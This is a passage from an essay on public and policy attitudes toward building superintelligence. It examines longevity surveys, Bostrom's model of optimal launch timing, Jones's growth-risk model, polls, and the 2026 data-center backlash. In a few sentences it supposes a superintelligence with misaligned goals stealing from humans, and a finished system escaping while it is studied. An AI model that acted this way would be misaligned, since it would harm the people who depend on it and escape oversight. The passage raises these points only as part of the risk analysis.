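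Some of the reluctance is a fear of decades of frailty. Donner and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 Americans how long they would like to live. About 74% chose 120 years or more if someone could guarantee their health, compared with 57% without the guarantee. Even the lower figure is well above Pew's 38%, so the wording and sample matter. Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked 911 adults of different ages whether they would take a pill that let them live forever at their current age. A third said yes, 42% said no and the rest were unsure.

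A believer in gradual adoption can say that these people will change their minds when the time comes. Some evidence supports this. Tsevat and colleagues (1998) asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 or older how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health instead of their current state. About 41% would not give up any time. A 40-year-old who says that 90 years are plenty may well think differently at 89. However, these patients were valuing ordinary life with familiar medicine, so we can't infer that they would have accepted a brain implant or a silicon body.

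### When patients changed the rules

AIDS activism is strong evidence that sick people can overcome official caution. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. In the main trial, 19 of the 137 people on the placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. Activists wanted other drugs to arrive faster. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from the group ACT UP and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 180. Later that month the agency issued rules that allowed it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after fewer trials. It later let patients who could not join a trial obtain promising drugs, and from 1992 it could approve a drug based on early signs of benefit, such as a higher count of immune cells.

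The activists also learned the science and won seats on the committees that planned research, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). This made some of them more cautious. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms were assigned to take AZT either immediately or later. Immediate treatment raised immune-cell counts, but after three years 92% of those treated immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, an activist organisation, opposed quick approval of a new drug, saquinavir, and asked for a large trial first. Drugs of that type, combined with older ones, soon made the disease much less deadly, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by 47% in 1997.

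So patients can get rules changed, though they don't always want weaker ones. The AIDS activists' argument would not work for every technology. The FDA was protecting them from a risk to their own bodies, and they could answer that they were dying anyway.

Right-to-try laws let people with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved options ask a company for a drug that has passed only the first stage of human testing, without going through the FDA. About forty states had such laws before Congress passed a national one in 2018. Few patients have used the federal law, and the FDA's yearly summaries have listed only a handful of drugs. By contrast, the FDA receives well over a thousand requests a year through its older program for access to experimental treatments, and approves about 99% of them.

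This is poor evidence that patients don't want risky drugs. The older scheme already worked for most patients who could find a willing company, and the new law doesn't oblige any company to supply a drug. It does show that people who desperately want something, even with a legal right behind them, get little unless somebody is willing to provide it.

Montana provides better evidence for gradual adoption. The state first passed a right-to-try law that gave terminally ill people access to experimental treatments. Within ten years, it had opened that access to healthy people. It removed the requirement to be terminally ill in 2023, with support from people who want to extend healthy life, and began to license clinics to sell the treatments in 2025.

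### Many consents do not make one

Kurzweil describes a case in which each small step looks harmless but the total change does not. Surgeons replace a few of his neurons with artificial ones, and he is still the same man. They continue region by region, and after each operation he and his friends agree that nothing essential has changed. But the result is the same as if the surgeons had built a copy of him and destroyed the original, which he would not regard as survival. He leaves the puzzle open, since the atoms in an ordinary body also change all the time. His consent to each operation does not settle whether he should accept the result.

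Medicine adds the problem that other people may bear the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of a thousand new treatments saves its patients' lives but adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a worldwide disaster. Any one of them looks well worth the risk. Together they bring a 9.5% chance of disaster, which would also fall on people who never took any of them. The tiny thefts of Glover's bandits add up in the same way. A patient can consent to the danger to herself but not to the danger to her neighbours.

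Joy gives antibiotics as a real, smaller example. They may help the person who takes them, but overuse breeds resistant bacteria that harm others. Doctors therefore refuse some patients who ask for antibiotics and are willing to accept the side effects. Transplants of animal organs could pass new viruses to people, so American guidelines ask recipients to agree to lifelong monitoring and not to give blood. Doctors do not treat the patient's consent as enough in either case.

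Kurzweil's point about delay is a fair reply, because refusal also harms people who did not agree to it. If a government bans research that would have cured a disease, patients who would have accepted the risk die. Neither side can therefore settle the matter by appealing to consent. Somebody has to compare the lives a technology would save with those it would endanger, and Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk a longer life could justify.

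The demand for medical cures also leads less directly to superintelligence than the argument requires. A cancer patient wants the tumour gone and usually doesn't care whether a chemist or a machine found the drug. She adds to the demand for general AI only if narrower medical systems could not have found it. The companies that build the most powerful systems also earn much of their money from programmers and offices, and these customers have no deadly illness pushing them to accept the risks. Illness gives the companies a sympathetic reason to continue, but it may explain little of what they do.

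Some patients also refuse treatment, especially when doctors explain the alternatives well. Temel and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 151 people with advanced lung cancer to ordinary cancer care alone or with early palliative care, which aims to provide comfort and help patients understand their illness. Among those who died during the study, 33% of the early palliative group had aggressive treatment near the end of life, compared with 54% of the others. Yet the early palliative group had a longer median survival, 11.6 months compared with 8.9.

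A patient who refuses a treatment avoids its side effects, but not a danger that other people's treatments create. If a third of adults really would take Barnett and Helphrey's pill, they would be a huge market even if everyone else refused it. People who want to refuse that kind of danger have to do it by voting, preferably while they are still well.

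## How much risk a longer life could justify

Anyone who votes on superintelligence has to decide how much danger a longer life is worth. Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and finds that the answer is surprisingly large. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so within months, and a successful operation would bring many healthy years. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts the gun down is safe, while about 170,000 people would still die every day if humanity gave up superintelligence.

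Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, meaning everyone now alive. His paper uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway and leaves out possible future generations. Much of the dispute about the paper is over that choice.

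### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

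If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If success brought only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33%.

Both limits are well above what most experts expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the median forecast of human extinction at around 5%, and uses 15% for a wider class of disasters that includes permanent loss of human control. It also cites surveys of over 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

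The 97% figure is a very unattractive break-even point. At that risk, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, so they would accept almost certain death for an expected gain of two years. The more interesting question is what people should do when they can wait for the risk to fall.

### When waiting stops paying

A heart patient might postpone surgery to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. The same trade-off gives a rule for when to launch superintelligence. Let m0 be a person's yearly hazard of dying before the launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one, when the person would live another 1/m1 years on average. Let P be the present risk that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety research reduces P at a rate s.

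Now suppose the launch is postponed by a short time d. The person has a chance m0 × d of dying first and losing the (1 − P)/m1 years that a launch offered. In return, the person lives through the time d, and the risk falls by sP × d, which is worth sP × d/m1 years. The loss and the gains balance when

m0(1 − P) = m1 + sP, or P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s).

Waiting increases expected years of life as long as the risk is above this threshold. In Appendix A, Bostrom writes expected years of life as a function of the launch date and finds the maximum by calculus. The best delay is (1/s) × ln[P₀(m0 + s)/(m0 − m1)], where P₀ is the risk at the start. The risk takes exactly this long to fall from P₀ to the threshold, so the two derivations agree.

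For the average person, m0 is 1/40. If s is 0.1, the threshold is 19%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.5 years to reach it. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give 9.4 years, because they let the risk fall by 10% a year, slightly faster than s = 0.1. (One entry looks like a slip. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

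Slower safety research justifies a longer wait only up to a point. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, because most of it is soon gone, and 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year. If it falls by just 1% a year, the best course is to launch at once, since waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. At the 15% risk in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the average person in this model would also launch at once.

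The rule is therefore about when to launch, and it rarely supports refusing forever. In this simple version, people should give up superintelligence for good only if the risk is above 97% and nobody can reduce it.

### Why illness changes the date

The threshold depends on m0, so people in better or worse health should prefer different dates. The table uses the same starting risk of 50% and s = 0.1.

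| Expected years without superintelligence | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Preferred delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 13 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 20 | 33% | 4 years |
| 8 | 55% | none |

Anyone with less than about ten years to live would launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. A sick person and a healthy person can be equally willing to take risks and both want as many years as possible, but still disagree because the sick person is unlikely to be alive when the odds improve.

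Society can choose only one launch date, and no date suits everyone. Suppose it picks the date that is best for the person with 40 expected years. The person with 60 expected years would have preferred to wait longer but loses little, with a life expectancy of 972 years instead of 985. The patient with eight expected years has only a 31% chance of living to see the launch, and her life expectancy falls from 700 years to about 350. If society instead launches at once to help her, the life expectancy of the person with 60 expected years drops from 985 years to 700.

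Bostrom finds that the best date moves closer if society gives extra weight to the worse off, a principle called prioritarianism. The sick and the old have less time to wait, and the poor and miserable have less to lose. The younger populations of poor countries don't quite reverse this. Young people can wait longer, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones.

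This depends on who counts as badly off. One could argue that an 80-year-old has already had a full life and that a child has the stronger claim, which would favour a later launch. Bostrom disagrees. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose. He thinks that having lived less so far doesn't give the 10-year-old a stronger claim to it. The example is persuasive, but both people in it would die at the same age, so it doesn't settle what to do when an early launch could kill a child of ten in order to save someone of eighty.

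A more basic problem is that the model treats a person's yearly hazard as constant, which may suit some chronic illnesses but not ordinary ageing. It gives a 40-year-old with 40 years left a 2.5% chance of dying this year. In the United States the actual figure is about 0.2%, and it reaches 1% only at around sixty. The same reasoning still applies if m0 is the hazard at the moment of decision, and on these figures a 40-year-old would wait nearly twenty years instead of 9.5.

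The same discrepancy appears for the world as a whole. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.76% of the population a year, whereas an annual hazard of 2.5% would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. With a hazard of 0.76%, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 15%, the best course is to wait about eight years instead of launching at once, or slightly less because today's population is ageing. The rule still holds after this correction, but the case for hurrying becomes much weaker for everyone except the old and the seriously ill.

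### What the thousandth year is worth

So far every year of life has counted equally, including years many centuries away. Bostrom first applies a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. The 1,400 years are then equivalent to about 33 present years and the 40 years to about 18, which reduces the 97% limit to 44%. He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, and finally that people value extra years less the more they already have.

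The limits in the table follow from his formulas. The delays come from his own tables and are for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
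| Extra years lose value | 61% | 8.4 years |

The best delay changes much less than the limit does, but the table covers only one combination of starting risk and safety progress. If the risk falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

A high discount rate can also bring the best launch date forward if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement soon. If life would only be longer, they have less reason to risk a launch.

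The adjustment for diminishing value is fairly mild. Bostrom takes it from studies in health economics and values a life of x years at x^0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept if the chance of winning were just over 60%. Many people would surely want much better odds. Applying preferences about ordinary lifespans to a life of 1,400 years is also questionable.

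Some people may see no value in very long lives. A 40-year-old might expect to reach 80, want to reach 90 (the median ideal in Pew's survey), and not care about living any longer. She can gain at most ten years, so the most risk a longer life could justify for her is 1 − 40/50, or 20%. Bostrom thinks that people who say seventy or so years are enough are mostly thinking of the pain, frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. In surveys, more people chose to live to 120 when they were guaranteed good health. This partly supports him, but it doesn't show that people would risk everyone's life to live longer.

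### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. His reason is that safety researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors. In his more elaborate model, once such a system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

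The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half, for example from 50% to 26%. Five more years, with the risk falling 5% a year, would bring it down only to about 20%, while 12% of the people waiting would die at his assumed death rate. If AGI already existed and carried a 50% risk, the best pause in this version would therefore be 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away and people could have it today, they should in many cases take it now and then pause, because a year of research on the real system is worth more than several years of preparation.

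The conclusion depends heavily on that burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumes its size rather than measuring it. If the burst doesn't come, the people who hurried will have given up five years of research for nothing. Researchers must also be able to keep the finished system from escaping or being stolen while they study whether it is safe.

Tests could help them decide. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk at the start, and it is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five on average. Even such weak tests improve the result, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario,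 testing raises the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it cuts the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk slightly. This works only if the people in charge are prepared to stop when a test fails.

Developers must also be able to pause without falling behind their rivals. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the example. Rivals would therefore have to agree to a longer pause, and he suggests that American and Chinese projects might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period under inspection.

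He is warier of early and open-ended pauses. People might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, making progress more abrupt when it resumed. A temporary moratorium could also become permanent through repeated extensions, without anyone having decided on a lasting refusal. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, their successors may have their own reasons to postpone again when the planned date arrives.

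### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and most of that work weighs the risk against economic growth, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). In a prominent example, *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a planner who wants to maximize total welfare should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction.

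In a simple version of this model, let g be the yearly growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds g to consumption but brings an expected loss of δ × v, so the planner continues while g is greater than δ × v. As people become richer, v rises because further consumption adds less to their lives, as a second car adds less than the first, while they would still lose everything if they died.

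Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk is 1% a year, and v starts at 6. The planner stops when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption brings the same increase in welfare, that takes 40 years. By then, the total risk of extinction is 33%, and people are about 55 times richer if they survive. If the benefits of wealth level off faster (relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

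Jones asks when to stop using a dangerous technology, whereas Bostrom asks when to start. In Jones's model every year of use adds danger, so delay does not make the technology safer. But as Bostrom notes, Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Extra wealth soon loses its value to people who are already comfortable, while extra life loses its value more slowly. Prosperity alone therefore gives people in rich countries only a weak reason to gamble on superintelligence, and most of the case for taking large risks depends on medical advances that extend life.

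### Future generations and the people we love

On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, and extinction is far worse than the deaths of those now alive. The same timing rule can roughly represent this view. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, m0 becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and m1 is close to zero. With an invented figure of 0.1% for m0 and s still at 0.1, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to 1%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 39 years to fall that far, four times as long as for the average person in Bostrom's model. He had argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that on an impersonal view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

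His change of emphasis dismayed some admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom can always disown the reckless conclusions by saying they follow from one particular viewpoint. The thought of Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He has also told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a sensible moral outlook. Governments in practice, he told them, care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future.

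He is probably right about governments, but people who care less about the future can still care whether there is one. Many want their children to have grandchildren, or want the world to go on after they die. A small sacrifice for this wish greatly reduces the risk. Suppose the person with 40 expected years, who would launch after 9.5 years, is willing to give up a tenth of the life expectancy that this date offers. That person can then wait about twenty years, by which time the risk has fallen from 19% to 7%.

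Bostrom does discuss love for people who are already alive. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, so he expects these feelings roughly to cancel out. This only partly answers the worry about children, because it covers the wish that they live as long as possible but not the wish that they have descendants.

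Another objection draws on one of his footnotes, which allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Each person has the same prospects either way, as long as they don't know which group they will be in. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, in which nearly eight billion people die so that about 250 million can live very long lives. Yet the first is arguably worse, because it would probably end humanity altogether.

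Bostrom has replied that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and that he never called it acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that such killing produces extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors. His first point is fair, and it is why his later models matter more. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is less convincing here, because a developer who knowingly launches a machine with a large chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology progress.

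### If the cures do not come

The 1,400-year figure is based on the assumption that a superintelligence that doesn't kill people will cure them, and that everyone will get the cures. But ageing might be harder to cure than expected, or the owners of the cures might charge more than most people can pay. Suppose someone who survives the launch has only a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years and otherwise lives another 40. The average after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 25%.

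The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence, or the people who control it, might keep others alive in misery. If half of all failures left people with 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be about 65%. If all of them did, it would be just under 50%.

On the other hand, a superintelligence with the wrong goals need not kill anyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models one that can either trade with people or steal from them. In the model, even a very strong superintelligence may hold back, because it cannot steal what people have not yet produced. Bostrom likewise points out that the acceptable risk of misalignment (building a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours) could be higher than that of extinction. But people spared because they are useful would not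 necessarily get life-extending medicine, and that reason for sparing them disappears once machines can produce everything more cheaply without them.

Bostrom accepts that progress in ordinary medicine would also weaken the case for hurrying, since it lowers m0. He thinks that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching AGI. He does not estimate how likely such progress is, even though his advice to hurry depends on it.

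### What a government may impose

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, but nobody could opt out of a launch. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be committing assault, even if the operation doubled her life expectancy. So even if a launch would be prudent for most people, it doesn't follow that anyone may carry it out.

Haggstrom finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before a launch. This would be far better than leaving the decision to a few companies. Still, a majority cannot consent on behalf of the people it outvotes. If 60% of eight billion people voted for a launch, 3.2 billion would face a risk of death they had rejected.

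Defenders of a launch can reply, as Kurzweil did about medical research, that refusal also has victims. But most legal systems set stricter limits on exposing people to a new danger than on failing to rescue them from an old one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on the public. A 15% risk is 1,500 times as high. Governments do sometimes impose much greater risks, as when they conscript soldiers, but usually to protect the whole country from a threat rather than to lengthen its citizens' lives.

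The prospect of another thousand years of life could justify a less strict risk limit for superintelligence than for a factory. But a government that relied on this argument would have to show that people want those years enough to accept the risk, and it cannot learn that from a formula. Haggstrom suspects that most people, if asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question bizarre.

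## What the public says it wants and what it uses

Haggstrom was guessing about what most people would accept, but pollsters have asked Americans the broader question of whether anyone should build superintelligence. The fullest answers are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results.

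Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including the design of better AI. This is close to what Good had in mind. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% then said it should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16% wanted developers to go ahead, through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The rest were ambivalent or unsure.

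Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose building superhuman AI now, but more than half of those would allow it under a condition, so the claim that Americans reject the singularity is true only for now. Much would depend on who decides whether the condition has been met. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including about 11% who were happy with normal business processes.

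The institute released the poll together with its own call for a prohibition, so the wording deserves a close look. The description mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but it also included the claim that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Many respondents had probably never considered the subject and formed a view as they answered.

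Some respondents supported conflicting policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Those two policies are compatible, because slow development could follow a pause. But among the people who knew least about AI, 39% supported unrestricted development, even though the group's two favourite policies were heavy regulation and an immediate pause.

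### How the question changes the answer

Pew Research Center (2026) asks a milder question: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among 3,488 American adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. A person can be concerned about AI in daily life without wanting anyone to stop developing it, so these figures are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

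Poll results on the speed of AI development also depend on the answers offered. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares results from 2023. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, found that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. With a more detailed version of the question, 72% still chose slowing down, but 15% chose speeding up. The AIMS survey, an academic-style panel on attitudes to AI, let people answer that the pace was fine, and 30% did. Another 2.5% called it too slow and 19% were uncertain, which leaves about 49% who thought it too fast. The majority for slowing down in the AIPI poll may therefore include many people who are fairly content with the current pace.

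People are more sympathetic to AI when asked about its benefits. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both.

Medicine is the most popular reason to develop AI. Bryson Gillette found that 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts. Yet 57% of the same sample wanted it developed only after it is proven safe, or never. At least 40% therefore held both views, whereas Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and pausing afterwards. For superhuman AI, only 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason. The drop from 83% may come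 from distrust of superhuman machines or from unease about ending death, but we can't tell which because the question combined the two.

Patients may also want more from medicine than accuracy. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if an AI tool had been proven more accurate.

The effect of competition with China is harder to judge. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 60% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59% said the same of superhuman AI. Gallup surveyed about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 and found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% also wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, so at least 59% held both views.

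In 2024 AIPI asked voters to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. However, the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few voters would oppose. In a fairer test, pollsters would tell a random half of the sample that China will continue developing AI whatever America does, then compare the two halves' answers. None of these three polls did that, so they don't show how much of the support for restraint would remain after voters heard the argument that someone else will build extremely powerful AI.

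### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In Pew's 2025 results for all 25 countries, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

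A ban also has support outside America. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Control AI, another campaign group, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

China matters more for any joint refusal. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey was online, its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the question was about products, not superintelligence. Still, a Chinese government that wanted to continue development would probably face less public resistance than an American one.

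### What people do

People who worry about AI also use it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The *Financial Times* reported that month that about 5% of them paid for it, which would be some 40 million people. Around the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in some part of their business. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them very little or not at all. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that Americans were using chatbots more than ever.

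Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences", and often trust them more than survey answers. On this view, hundreds of millions of users have already shown that they want AI by using it, and their complaints to pollsters are weak evidence of what they want.

Using a product and voting on a rule are different choices. Suppose a freelance translator fears superintelligence but uses a chatbot every day because it saves her ten hours a week. If she gives it up, she loses clients to translators who kept theirs, and the chatbot loses one of its 800 million weekly users, which doesn't change what AI companies do. Now suppose her country holds a referendum on a worldwide treaty against training more powerful systems. The limit would apply to her competitors too, and she could keep the chatbot she has. She can sensibly keep using it and vote for the treaty.

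Her vote is very unlikely to decide the referendum, just as her subscription is very unlikely to decide the future of AI. But if she gives up the chatbot, she loses ten hours a week whether or not anyone follows her. If she votes and her side loses, she has lost almost nothing, and if it wins, the result binds everyone. Companies in a race face the same problem when they consider stopping alone.

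Adoption figures are good evidence that people find present AI useful, but not that they want what Good, Vinge or Kurzweil described. Buying a chatbot would be evidence of a wish for the singularity only if people could instead buy the same chatbot without a singularity to follow, and nobody offers them that choice. Their subscriptions still help to pay for the next model, so companies can build something that many of their customers would vote against.

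Opinions about AI vary somewhat with use. Among daily users, 39% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people in the AI industry. Using AI may make people more relaxed about it, or those who are already relaxed may be more willing to use it. But even among daily users, heavy regulation was more popular than no restrictions. Concern in Pew's surveys stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, so the spread of chatbots has not made the country as a whole less worried.

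Polls are an imperfect test of what the public wants, because respondents can support a pause without giving anything up, and pollsters rarely mention the drawbacks. If the translator learned that the treaty would raise her taxes or delay a treatment she needed, she might change her mind. Elections are a somewhat better test, because voters have to weigh AI against other issues they care about.

### The elections of November 2026

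AI had become a political issue by the time Americans voted for Congress on 3 November 2026. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published in late September, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Most of the argument was about data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local ballot measures to restrict them, across ten states, and reports that voters sided against the industry in all but one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two exceptions. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules.

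Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend on how pollsters asked. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes in a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives much higher figures from an NBC News exit poll.

| Voters' answer | Share |
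|---|---|
| AI was what drove their vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |
| AI data centers were the country's most important issue (NBC, before the election) | 3% |
| Data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | 23% |
| Data centers were a crucial or major factor (NBC exit poll) | 56% |
| They would oppose a new data center in their community (NBC exit poll) | 76% |

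These results are compatible because the first two questions made people pick one issue, while the exit poll let them call any number of issues important. Roughly nine in ten voters told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same about the cost of living, so 56% is fairly modest. When CBS asked for a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

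Whether data centers decided any major race is disputed. Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which Republicans had held for decades. Texas matters especially because about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 is planned there. But the president was very unpopular, and CBS News (2026) attributed the Democratic victory to the economy and opposition to Trump, without mentioning AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had announced a halt to new data center permits before the election.

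The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers some evidence that opposition to data centers affected votes. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and some voters may have adopted their preferred candidate's view of data centers rather than chosen the candidate because of it. *Reason* notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centers and the parties no longer differed on the issue.

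No ballot measure asked voters about superintelligence. The closest they came was asking about data centers, which people had many reasons to dislike. When the same August survey asked for reasons in respondents' own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed general distrust of AI and its industry. That distrust may be more widespread than these answers suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters opposed data centers near them. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* event that voters were angry because they felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control".

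That feeling could turn into support for a limit on superintelligence, but politicians could also satisfy much of it more easily. A quiet data center that used little water, paid for its own electricity and stood far from any town would meet most of the objections people gave, but a company could still train a superintelligence in it.

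## Technologies that societies refused, delayed or failed to stop

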